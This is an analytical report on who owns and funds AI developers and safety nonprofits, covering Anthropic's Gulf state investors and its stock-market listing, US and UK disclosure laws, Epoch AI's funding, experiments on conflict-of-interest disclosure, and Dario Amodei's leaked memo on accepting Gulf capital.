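Anthropic's prospectus gave exact figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes. It also disclosed that Amazon holds notes it could convert into more shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Converting them all would raise Amazon's stake from 14.6% to 23.6%, although a cap currently prevents this. Anthropic's May announcement had not mentioned the notes.

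A company that lists on a stock exchange must also describe its main risks. Anthropic acknowledged that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that this creates conflicts of interest. It had much less reason to explain this in a press release.

The 5% reports apply only to voting shares, so an investor could own a large amount of Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock without filing one. A foreign state that wanted profits and a business relationship could do the same if Anthropic agreed to sell it that stock.

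Most state funds own far less than 5% of a leading lab. The most useful document for tracking these stakes is Form 13F, which lists a large investment manager's holdings and is due within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Foreign managers must also file if they do business through American channels, and Saudi Arabia's PIF disclosed its SpaceX shares on this form. The first filings to include Anthropic will show holdings on 31 December 2026 and are due in mid-February 2027.

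MGX has voluntarily disclosed enough to estimate the minimum size of its stake in Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that its shares had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). The shares cannot have gained more than they were worth, so MGX held at least about 206 million of them. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of Anthropic, which implies about 13.3 billion shares in total and a stake of at least about 1.5% for MGX.

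MGX and its funds must therefore own at least 1.5% of Anthropic, assuming the whole gain is on shares they hold. The true figure is higher, because this calculation assumes the shares cost nothing. No one could have worked this out from Anthropic's list of significant investors.

### New York's ownership rule

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large AI developers to report their main owners to the state. The act now defines these "large frontier developers" by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

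The New York statute, published in the State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a private developer to list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer need only list owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew this disclosure every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day.

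OpenAI, which is still private, will have to report its nonprofit foundation and any other owner above 5%. Anthropic would have had to report Amazon and Google if it had stayed private, but its listing in November raised its threshold to 50%. It might not have to report anyone, because the founders' company has 50.1% of general votes but no claim on profits, and the section does not explain whether an "interest" means votes or a claim on profits.

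The public might not see the ownership lists. A state office must publish the names of developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the section does not specify whether the office will also name their owners. The act is clearer about safety documents. A developer that removes information from a published version must describe what it removed and justify the removal, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

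Even if New York published every list, few foreign state investors would be on them. A Gulf fund that owns 1% or 2% of a lab is below both thresholds.

### Following a 1% stake to its owner

Suppose a Gulf government's sovereign fund puts money into an investment fund run by an American manager. The investment fund sets up a holding company to buy 1% of Anthropic, or about 133 million shares, which would cost about $11 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

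| Link in the chain | Before Anthropic's listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company | On Anthropic's private list of shareholders | Too small to need a 5% report |
| Investment fund's manager | Public only if someone announces the purchase | Public, through Form 13F |
| Sovereign fund | Hidden | Hidden |
| Government | Hidden | Hidden |

Before the listing, the public may not learn that any part of this chain exists. Afterwards, it can trace the shares as far as the American manager, but Form 13F doesn't require the manager to name its investors. The public therefore can't see the link between the sovereign fund and the investment fund, or the government behind it. CFIUS could ask who the investors are, but it would keep the answer confidential.

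The sovereign fund would have been visible after the listing if it had managed the shares itself, as PIF does. It may still become visible later, since venture funds often hand listed shares over to their investors instead of selling them. The sovereign fund would then hold the Anthropic shares directly and might have to report them, which would make its name public some time after it supplied the money.

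Outsiders know that MGX is the manager, but not everyone whose money it manages. Varghese reported that its first fund closed with $49 billion in investor commitments. If that fund owns some of the Anthropic shares, its outside investors are entitled to part of any profit on them.

Before selling shares privately to a fund, Anthropic could have asked it to identify the people behind it. The company can't ask first when a fund buys shares on the Nasdaq. Listing gives the public more information about large shareholders but reduces the company's ability to choose them.

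### Charities

American charities file an annual return, Form 990, with the IRS. It includes a schedule of major donors, but a charity may remove their names and addresses from the public copy. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, must reveal their donors.

Researchers can sometimes identify a safety group's donors from the donors' own filings. American private foundations must list the grants they make in their tax returns. Foreign gifts can be harder to trace than American ones because this method does not work for foreign foundations that file no American return, or for people abroad who give directly.

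Donor-advised funds further hide the original donor. The donor puts money into an account at a sponsoring charity and later recommends where it should go. Legally, the sponsor makes the gift, so the recipient's return can show the sponsor's name instead of the donor's.

Donor privacy is worth protecting because someone who funds an unpopular cause may fear losing a job or receiving threats. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their lists of major donors, because the state's need for the lists did not justify the risk of deterring people from giving. The case for privacy is much weaker when the donor is a foreign government.

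In 2025, Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, introduced the Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act. According to his office, the bill would end this privacy for significant contributions from foreign governments and political parties by requiring think tanks and nonprofits to disclose them publicly. Gooden and five other members of Congress have since written to the Justice Department asking it to investigate foreign interference in American AI policy.

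The bill is narrower than Gooden's concern about "undisclosed foreign interests". A safety group would have to disclose a large grant from the British government but not one from a private British billionaire. The bill also would not cover gifts from Neville Roy Singham, the American in Shanghai, unless someone could show that the money came from the Chinese state.

### Universities

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts twice a year. The threshold applies to the total from one source in a calendar year, so a donor cannot avoid it by splitting a gift within that year. The law classifies private donors by citizenship or, if that is unknown, by where they live. A French engineer with US permanent residence is therefore a foreign source under Section 117, although election law treats the same person as domestic.

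The duty can be hard to apply when foreign support does not arrive as a payment. In 2014 the University of California, Berkeley and Tsinghua University set up a joint institute in Shenzhen, China, whose subjects included data science. The Daily Beast reported in 2023 that Berkeley had not disclosed $220 million from the Chinese authorities for a campus there. The university said this was because it had not yet determined the value of the unfinished buildings.

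Members of Congress were concerned that the partnership could help China with technologies that have military uses, including AI. The Department of Education opened an investigation into Berkeley's foreign funding reports in April 2025. The case shows that disclosure depends heavily on how a gift is defined, since a building in Shenzhen may benefit an American university's researchers even if no money enters the university's accounts.

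In March 2025 the House of Representatives passed the DETERRENT Act, a bill that would lower the general reporting threshold from $250,000 to $50,000. Universities would have to report gifts of any size from certain countries, including China. Like Gooden's bill, it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Acting for a foreign principal

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) covers what people do for foreigners as well as what they receive from them. People must register with the Justice Department if they act in the United States as agents of a foreign principal and, for example, lobby officials or try to change public opinion on policy. The principal can be a government, a company, a charity or a private person abroad. The department publishes agents' contracts and regular accounts of their income and spending.

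An organisation that takes foreign money becomes an agent only if it also acts at the funder's order or request, or under its direction or control. An evaluator that receives an unrestricted grant from a Norwegian foundation and decides for itself what to test has no duty to register. It might have one if the foundation asked it to lobby senators for a particular clause in a bill. "Request" is vague, so a group that regularly discusses its plans with a funder may not know when advice has become a request.

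Several exemptions matter for AI organisations:

- Private, non-political business is exempt, so ordinary work on an investment or a sale does not normally require registration.
- Academic and scientific work is exempt, but not if it extends to political activity. This would probably cover testing a model, but not a campaign for a law based on the results.
- Someone who registers under the ordinary lobbying law can usually avoid FARA, provided that no foreign government or political party is the principal or the main beneficiary.

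The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is vague, so it is easy to accuse a group of breaking it. Senator Ted Cruz's 2024 complaint about a British AI policy group cited activities as routine as answering government consultations, according to the law firm Wiley's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Prosecution is much less likely. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under FARA to conduct that resembles traditional espionage.

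Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began in July 2025, applies only to work for foreign states and bodies linked to them. Anyone a foreign state directs to influence British politics, including by lobbying ministers or members of parliament, must register within 28 days. A stricter tier covers almost any activity directed by certain states, initially Russia and Iran.

Under both American and British rules, a large gift may need no registration while a small one does. If the United Arab Emirates paid half of a British think tank's general costs and gave it no instructions, the think tank would not have to register, but a consultant who received £5,000 from the same government to lobby one member of parliament would have to. Yet the think tank has more to lose by offending the Emirates, so its conflict of interest is more serious.

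### Voluntary disclosure at Epoch AI

Some nonprofits publish much more than the law requires. One is Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and tests models' mathematical ability. Its *Our Funding* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, nearly all with a sum, a date and a purpose. An earlier version included only gifts above $100,000.

Epoch AI has received about $50 million since 2022 in gifts with published sums. About 96% of that came from one American grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI calls itself independent and says it insists on editorial freedom. But it is financially dependent on Coefficient Giving, because so much of its donated money comes from there. Readers can work that out only because Epoch AI publishes the sums.

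The list also includes a foreign donor whose identity might have stayed hidden under the tax rules. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who helped create Skype, gave $600,000 through a donor-advised fund in January 2025. That is a little over 1% of the total, so Epoch AI could lose his support without much difficulty.

Epoch AI discloses less about its clients. It names those that pay for research or advice, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Britain's science ministry and the European Union's AI Office, but does not say how much they paid. It may also omit contracts worth less than $30,000. A model evaluation for Google DeepMind could have brought in $50,000 or several million dollars, and the larger sum would pose a much greater risk to Epoch AI's judgement.

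Epoch AI also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of what it calls a diversified portfolio, but it does not name the companies. Publishing the holdings would let readers check whether it owns shares in labs whose models it tests.

Disclosure can also come too late. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. It revealed only in December that OpenAI had paid for the work, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI later said that its contract had restricted what it could reveal, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. A group that promises transparency can keep that promise only if its contracts allow disclosure.

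Voluntary disclosure also gives readers the least information about the groups they may most need to know about, because a group with an embarrassing funder has the strongest reason to publish nothing. Readers can't tell such a group from one that publishes nothing to protect its donors' privacy.

### Experiments on disclosure

*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, pointed out that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The idea is that people who know about an adviser's conflict will treat the advice with caution. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

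Some participants, called estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held. Others, called advisers, could examine the jar closely before suggesting a figure to the estimator. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. The researchers paid one group of advisers more when the estimator guessed accurately and two other groups more when the estimator guessed high, which created a conflict of interest. They told estimators about the conflict in only one of those two groups.

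| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Estimators' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high guesses, conflict hidden | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high guesses, conflict disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest left the estimators worse off and the advisers better off. Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict, raising their average suggestion by $4. Estimators did become more sceptical, guessing about $6 below the advice instead of $3.35 below it. But this extra caution of $2.67 was smaller than the rise in the advice, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher than when the conflict was hidden.

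The researchers proposed two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to give biased advice because the estimator has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and again found that disclosure can backfire. A later paper, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added more evidence of perverse effects.

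Other researchers did not find the same harm. The title of a 2013 paper by the economists Ismayilov and Potters, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, fairly summarises its result. Overall, the evidence is mixed. Disclosure sometimes makes advice worse, and it protects people less reliably than policymakers assume.

Results also depend on whether advisers can avoid the conflict. One later study reproduced the perverse effect when advisers had no choice about how they were paid. When advisers could choose, those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. Disclosure rules may therefore do most good before an organisation accepts money, when it can still refuse in order to avoid publicity.

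None of these experiments involved AI evaluators or foreign states. The coin-jar advisers were strangers with small sums at stake and no professional reputation to protect. An evaluator that exaggerated as freely could lose the trust of governments and other clients once someone repeated its tests. But the estimators only had to allow for a simple incentive to guess high. A legislator who reads that a Gulf fund supports an evaluator has no obvious way to decide how much to adjust for that when reading its report, or even in which direction.

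The experiments apply even less to a lab's list of shareholders, because a company is not advising anyone when it names MGX as an investor. Publishing the list helps mainly because journalists and researchers can add up a state's holdings across several labs, as the Quincy Institute did with foreign gifts to think tanks, and look for decisions that match the state's interests.

In the 2011 experiments, people discounted biased advice better when they could see it beside unbiased advice. A government that receives a safety report from an evaluator with a conflict of interest could therefore commission a second one from a group with no tie to the funder and read the two together. The experiments suggest this would be more useful than a funding statement alone.

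## The argument over Anthropic's Gulf investors

Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a memo to staff explaining why the company would seek investment from two other Gulf monarchies, the UAE and Qatar. The memo leaked, so outsiders can test each of his reasons against what happened next.

### From the FTX sale to the stock market

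Anthropic has had foreign money since its first funding round, which the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn led in 2021. Gulf state money arrived later and indirectly, through the crypto exchange FTX, which had bought about 8% of Anthropic before it collapsed in 2022. In March 2024 the exchange's administrators agreed to sell roughly two thirds of that stake for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* also mentions an Emirati buyer, but wrongly describes Anthropic as holding shares in FTX.

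The proceeds of the sale to Abu Dhabi went to FTX's bankruptcy estate, so Anthropic gained a Gulf state shareholder without receiving any of its money. The American Bazaar, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had turned down Saudi Arabia because of national security concerns. Anthropic did not stop the Abu Dhabi sale. It may therefore have objected to Saudi Arabia in particular and not to authoritarian governments in general, though "national security" could describe either objection.

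When President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive joined him to meet the Saudi crown prince, but Anthropic's leaders stayed away. According to Oladimeji's *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (2025), Amodei sent his memo on 20 July. About six weeks later, the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round.

The table shows how Anthropic ranked three state funds when it announced its last three private rounds. GIC is included for comparison, though it is not a Gulf fund. The valuations include the new money.

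| Round | Raised | Valuation | GIC (Singapore) | QIA (Qatar) | MGX (Abu Dhabi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | Significant investor | Significant investor | Not named |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | Joint lead | Significant investor | Co-lead |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Co-lead | Not named, though QIA said it took part | Significant investor |

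MGX had its most senior role in February, when Anthropic (2026) named it one of five co-leads. GIC put more than $4.5 billion into the three rounds, about 4% of the $108 billion raised. Its shares were worth about $15 billion at the listing price, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

MGX has not published what it paid. In February it was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). That cannot be its whole investment, because MGX reported a paper gain of about $20 billion after the first day of trading in November. Anthropic's valuation was then about 4.6 times its February level, so even $900 million invested in February would have gained little more than $3 billion.

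To make the rest of its gain on the May round, MGX would have needed to invest about $20 billion, nearly a third of the total. Anthropic is unlikely to have ranked such a large investor below ten others. So MGX probably owned a good deal of Anthropic before 2026, and Bloomberg described the February deal as "adding to its commitment". This is a guess, but some of its shares may have come from the FTX sale, since Mubadala helped to found MGX.

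Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised about $81 billion (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*). About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold. Anthropic also raised money from its business partners and from extra shares, and expected to keep about $117 billion in all.

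### Amodei's reasons

WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* published long extracts from the memo. Amodei accepted that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". But he thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. His case depends on five claims:

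- Anthropic does more for safety if it stays at the frontier, among the developers with the most capable models.
- It needs Gulf capital to stay there.
- Competitors will take Gulf money whatever Anthropic does.
- An investor with shares but no control gains little power over the company.
- A company can support a ban that applies to everyone, and still do the thing itself if the ban fails.

### Staying at the frontier

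In the published extracts, Amodei did not defend the claim about safety, perhaps because his staff already accepted it. The usual defence is that researchers need the strongest models to study how such models fail, and that a leading company has more say over laws and industry practices than one that has fallen behind. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's charter commits it to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", so its legal purpose presupposes building such systems.

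The main objection is that another well-funded competitor makes all the others hurry. Mowshowitz concluded from the same filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down on its own. He also read its core business plan as using AI to speed up AI development, and expecting to lose to rivals if this fails. A company that will slow down only when the others do adds to the race until they agree to slow down. It may still make the race safer if competitors copy its research or it helps pass better laws. Both effects are hard to measure, so reasonable people disagree about whether it does.

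Even if the claim is right, not all of the money Anthropic raises goes to safety. Anthropic expected the May 2026 round to pay for safety research, computing and products, but did not give the share for each. MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", according to The National (2026). (Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally.) MGX's statement closely follows Anthropic's own announcement, and an investor can praise safety research without giving anything up. A better test of MGX's attitude would be its reaction if Anthropic delayed a profitable model.

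### The need for Gulf capital

Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". This was plausible in July 2025, because competitors were planning enormous data centres and Anthropic's revenue was running at only about $5 billion a year in August, according to the company.

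Anthropic's later fundraising has weakened the claim. By the end of May 2026 it had raised $108 billion in three rounds, about as much as Amodei thought the whole region could offer. All the lead investors except GIC were American. Two days before the February round closed, Bloomberg's sources expected it to raise more than $20 billion, and it raised $30 billion. Some of the difference may be money that Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised. But if MGX put in less than $1 billion, it supplied under 4% of the round, and Anthropic could probably have replaced that money within days.

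Amodei could not have known this. Investors became keener as Anthropic's revenue rose, reaching an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026. QIA has not published what it invested, so the total from the Gulf is unknown. Amodei had hoped for "many billions" without conditions. If the Gulf funds supplied $8 billion over the three rounds, that would be about 7% of the money raised, which is useful but unlikely to determine whether Anthropic led the industry or dropped out of it.

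The listing weakened the claim further. Including its earlier cash, Anthropic now has nearly $250 billion, far more than it has committed to pay over the next year. That figure slightly overstates the improvement because Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of the new shares, and Zinner found that these purchases reduced, dollar for dollar, the financing the two companies had already offered.

Anthropic could need Gulf money again in the longer term, because its commitments come to roughly $900 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the October filing showed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would need almost ten years to cover the $650 billion of commitments that exceed its cash, even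 if it spent nothing on anything else. It expects its revenue to grow well beyond that rate. If it doesn't, sovereign funds will be among the few investors large enough to help.

For now, Anthropic cannot say that it needs new Gulf money to stay at the frontier. It also cannot stop Gulf funds from buying its shares on the Nasdaq, though it receives no money from those purchases. Refusing Gulf money today would mean refusing private share sales, loans and large contracts.

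### "Others will do it anyway"

Amodei was right about his competitors. OpenAI and xAI had both taken money from Gulf state funds before he wrote the memo, and both took more afterwards.

It is less clear that this excuses Anthropic. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can claim to have made no difference. Yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, Anthropic cannot excuse itself by pointing out that its shares are a small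 part of Abu Dhabi's wealth.

Glover accepted that the excuse can succeed when someone else would do exactly the same thing and refusing would change nothing, but he thought people tend to overlook side effects, such as the encouragement their example gives to others. He also discussed the opposing view of the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that people should not let evil into the world through their own actions even if it will arrive another way. Someone who holds this view would refuse the money no matter what OpenAI did.

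If Anthropic had refused MGX's money, the Abu Dhabi fund would probably have made less. MGX would have invested elsewhere, but few investments did as well as Anthropic. If the alternatives had gained $8 billion, for example, instead of $20 billion, the fund would have been $12 billion poorer. The $8 billion is hypothetical, and the effect of refusing could be smaller because some of the $20 billion may come from shares that Anthropic never sold to Abu Dhabi.

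Amodei's version of the argument is about competition. He believed that other companies were willing to train their largest models in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which put Anthropic "at a significant disadvantage". If those companies are also less careful, refusing Gulf money could make the world less safe by helping them to pull ahead. This argument is stronger than the bandits', because nobody is worse off when one bandit stays at home. However, its strength depends on how far Anthropic would have fallen behind without the money, and a few per cent of its fundraising probably made very little difference.

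### Shares without control

Amodei wanted "narrowly scoped, purely financial" investment that would give Gulf states no leverage. He has largely succeeded in denying them formal power, because Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust together control every board seat.

The FTX shares provide some evidence about informal power. In July 2025, sixteen months after Mubadala's company agreed to buy them, Anthropic was still arguing against large data centres in the Middle East, including the kind that Abu Dhabi badly wanted. But Anthropic had received none of that shareholder's money and was not yet asking for any, so the example shows only that a passive stake is fairly harmless by itself.

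Amodei admitted that the hope of future investment is different. He wrote that investors could gain "soft power" from that hope, and that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without conceding something. He proposed to find out how much the funds would provide without conditions, and then "hold firm if they ask".

This is a prediction about how Anthropic's leaders would behave under pressure. Outsiders cannot check it, because neither side would have much reason to publish such a request. But Anthropic's cash makes the promise easier to keep now than it was in 2025.

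Investors without control can also matter in a crisis. In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reported that some investors had opposing views. Such disagreement weakens the pressure investors can apply together, but it would offer less protection if several state funds wanted the same thing.

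### Favouring a ban and acting when it fails

Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy. He answered that it is consistent to want an activity banned for everyone, and then to take part reluctantly if the ban fails and everyone else is doing it.

People can often support a rule without following it before it takes effect. A shopkeeper may support a law closing all shops on Sundays and still open on Sundays until it passes, since closing alone would lose customers and give nobody else a day off. This reasoning fails when the act wrongs someone regardless of what other people do. For example, a judge who campaigns unsuccessfully for tougher bribery laws cannot then start taking bribes.

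Amodei's objection to Gulf data centres resembles the shopkeeper's position. He feared a "race to the bottom", in which companies gain an advantage by getting closer to Gulf governments, and thought only a central authority could stop it. The objection to enriching dictators is closer to the judge's, because the same rulers profit whether or not other companies also pay them. That objection therefore still applies after a ban has failed, and Amodei accepted enriching dictators as a downside.

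The charge of hypocrisy over data centres is weaker than Amodei's defence implies. Anthropic had, in his words, "vociferously pushed for not allowing big data centers in the Middle East". It then sought investment from the region, which he presented as a "less objectionable" way to make up lost ground, but it did not do what it had campaigned to ban. Its position on Gulf money changed more clearly, since it refused one Gulf monarchy's capital in 2024 and was seeking capital from two others by the middle of 2025.

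### The case against taking the money

Critics can accept all of Amodei's facts and still think he chose wrongly. Their most direct objection is that Anthropic has made a repressive government richer. The UAE bans political parties and has imprisoned critics such as Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that MGX was one of the listing's biggest winners. MGX's chairman oversees the country's national security.

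Abu Dhabi's funds already manage hundreds of billions of dollars, so it did not need this profit to pay its police, and the extra money probably has little effect on how many people the government imprisons. The objection is stronger as a charge of complicity. Anthropic says it works for the benefit of humanity, and it has given a state that jails peaceful critics a share of its profits and some of its good reputation.

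Critics can also argue that the relationship will deepen. Anthropic named two state funds as investors in September 2025 and four in February 2026, when Singapore's Temasek joined the other three. Amodei also wanted to sell Claude in the Gulf, which he thought would be purely positive if Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its rules on use. Each new Gulf investment or customer gives the company more to lose in a dispute with a Gulf government. But the evidence that Anthropic is becoming more dependent on the Gulf is mixed, because MGX ranked lower in May than in February, and the listing then raised far more than any Gulf fund had offered.

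The damage to Anthropic's credibility is easier to see. In a policy paper of May 2026, the company wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Its main example was the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. On 6 June, nine days after Anthropic announced that MGX was investing again, The Intercept pointed out that the company had not mentioned its part-owner Abu Dhabi, which the article called "a repressive and authoritarian monarchy".

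The Intercept is openly hostile to Anthropic, and some of its criticism is unfair. The policy paper was mostly about China, and Anthropic had named MGX in two funding announcements, so the stake was not secret. But Anthropic chose to warn about authoritarian governments in general. A legislator reading that warning would want to know that one such government owns shares in the company, and Anthropic could have told them in one sentence. The omission does not show that MGX influenced the paper. The size of the holding does not settle the question either, because MGX's stake of at least 1.5% carries a tiny share of the votes but was worth about $20 billion or more in November.

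Anthropic declined to comment on The Intercept's article. The closest it has come to a public reply is a 2025 statement to WIRED, which did not address shareholders. In it, spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that the supply chain for developing frontier AI should be on American soil, and that Anthropic serves customers in the Middle East under its usage policy.

Amodei gave a better reply in the memo, where he wrote that chips and data centres are dangerous in authoritarian hands because AI could bring military dominance or leverage over democracies. A shareholder who never sees the models gains neither. This distinction is sound and explains how Anthropic can campaign against chip exports while selling shares to MGX. It answers the worry about security, but the worry about credibility remains, because readers would still want to know who profits when Anthropic gives advice on authoritarian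 governments.

The last objection is about precedent. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the memo as proof that even companies known for their ethics give way when they need money. OpenAI and xAI had taken Gulf money before Anthropic did, so other labs did not need its example. The precedent may matter more to smaller safety-focused organisations, because an evaluator that receives an offer from an Emirati fund can now tell its staff that Anthropic accepted one.

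Anthropic may also have set a precedent for itself by accepting some Gulf governments as investors after refusing another. WIRED noted that the company had not said whether it still ruled out Saudi Arabia. None of its three later funding announcements named a Saudi fund, which suggests that it still did, although the announcements listed only the more important investors.

### What Anthropic said before and after

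If Gulf money has influenced Anthropic, the effect might appear in its public positions. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* notes that Amodei argued in a 2024 essay that democracies need to set the terms for powerful AI, partly to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries. In December 2025, three months after QIA invested, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips was the most important factor that could let China catch up (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

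| Subject | Before QIA invested | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who should lead in AI | Democracies should set the terms (The Decoder) | Democracies must lead (The Intercept) |
| Chips for China | Opposed exports of Nvidia's H20 (WIRED) | Opposed exports of the more powerful H200 (Chhabra) |
| Large data centres in the Gulf | Opposed them (WIRED) | Named no Gulf partner among its new computing deals in May 2026 (Anthropic) |
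| Gulf state money | Turned down Saudi Arabia (The American Bazaar) | Took money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and named no Saudi fund (Anthropic) |

Anthropic's position on China did not soften. Chhabra also testified that in September 2025 the company barred customers anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions. But this is a weak test of Gulf investors' influence, because China is not the investor. A Gulf fund with shares in American labs may even gain from rules that hold back their Chinese competitors.

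Gulf data centres are a much better test, because Anthropic's opposition to them conflicted directly with what Abu Dhabi wanted. The later evidence is limited. Anthropic's new deals were with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, so it appears to have kept its own computing away from Gulf partners, but the deals don't show whether it still argued that other companies should do the same.

Chhabra's testimony does not settle this. He praised the Trump administration for spreading American AI around the world and wanted that AI to run in "American data centers", which might include an American-run site in Abu Dhabi. His testimony is consistent with Nulty's remark about American soil, since Nulty was talking about developing models and Chhabra about supplying them to other countries. But someone trying not to offend an Emirati investor could comfortably have made either statement.

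Even a clear change would be hard to explain. The American and Emirati governments agreed on the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, before Amodei wrote his memo, and he had already concluded that the campaign against such projects had failed. Anthropic could have gone quiet because it had lost the argument, wanted to avoid another quarrel with the administration, or had new shareholders. Comparing it with a similar lab that had no Gulf money would help separate these explanations, but its closest rivals, OpenAI and xAI, both have Gulf investors and data-centre projects in the region.

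A future decision on chip exports to the UAE could provide better evidence. If Anthropic publicly opposed a licence that Abu Dhabi wanted while MGX still owned its shares, it would be taking a risk for its stated principles. Silence would be harder to interpret, unless documents showed that Anthropic had prepared an objection and dropped it.

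## Safety nonprofits with foreign donors

Two men who made fortunes in technology are the best-known foreign donors to nonprofits that test AI models, rate developers or campaign about AI. The British government also makes grants abroad. Politicians in Washington have mostly pursued other targets, especially donors they link to China.

### The main foreign donors

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian who led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021, has paid for AI safety work for more than a decade. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He is also a leading backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has provided about $150 million since 2019, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Some of that money came from other donors.

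The largest single gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a Canadian born in Russia who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent it to him unasked. The institute valued the gift at $665.8 million, about six times what foreign governments had given to 50 American think tanks over five years, according to the Quincy Institute. The Future of Life Institute probably received less in cash, because selling so many tokens pushes down their price.

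Buterin's gift to the institute was foreign and very large, but it gives him little leverage. He cannot take the money back, and the institute has enough of it to operate without another gift from him. The institute also makes grants to other organisations, which have more reason to worry about its opinion of them than about Buterin's.

The British government makes its main grants abroad through the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Part of the money comes from American AI companies, including OpenAI, so a researcher who accepts a grant from a foreign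 government may also be accepting money from an AI company.

### Jaan Tallinn and the groups that rate Anthropic

There is no sign that Estonia's government directs Jaan Tallinn's giving. His Anthropic shares are a bigger problem than his nationality, because he helps fund organisations that grade the company's safety practices.

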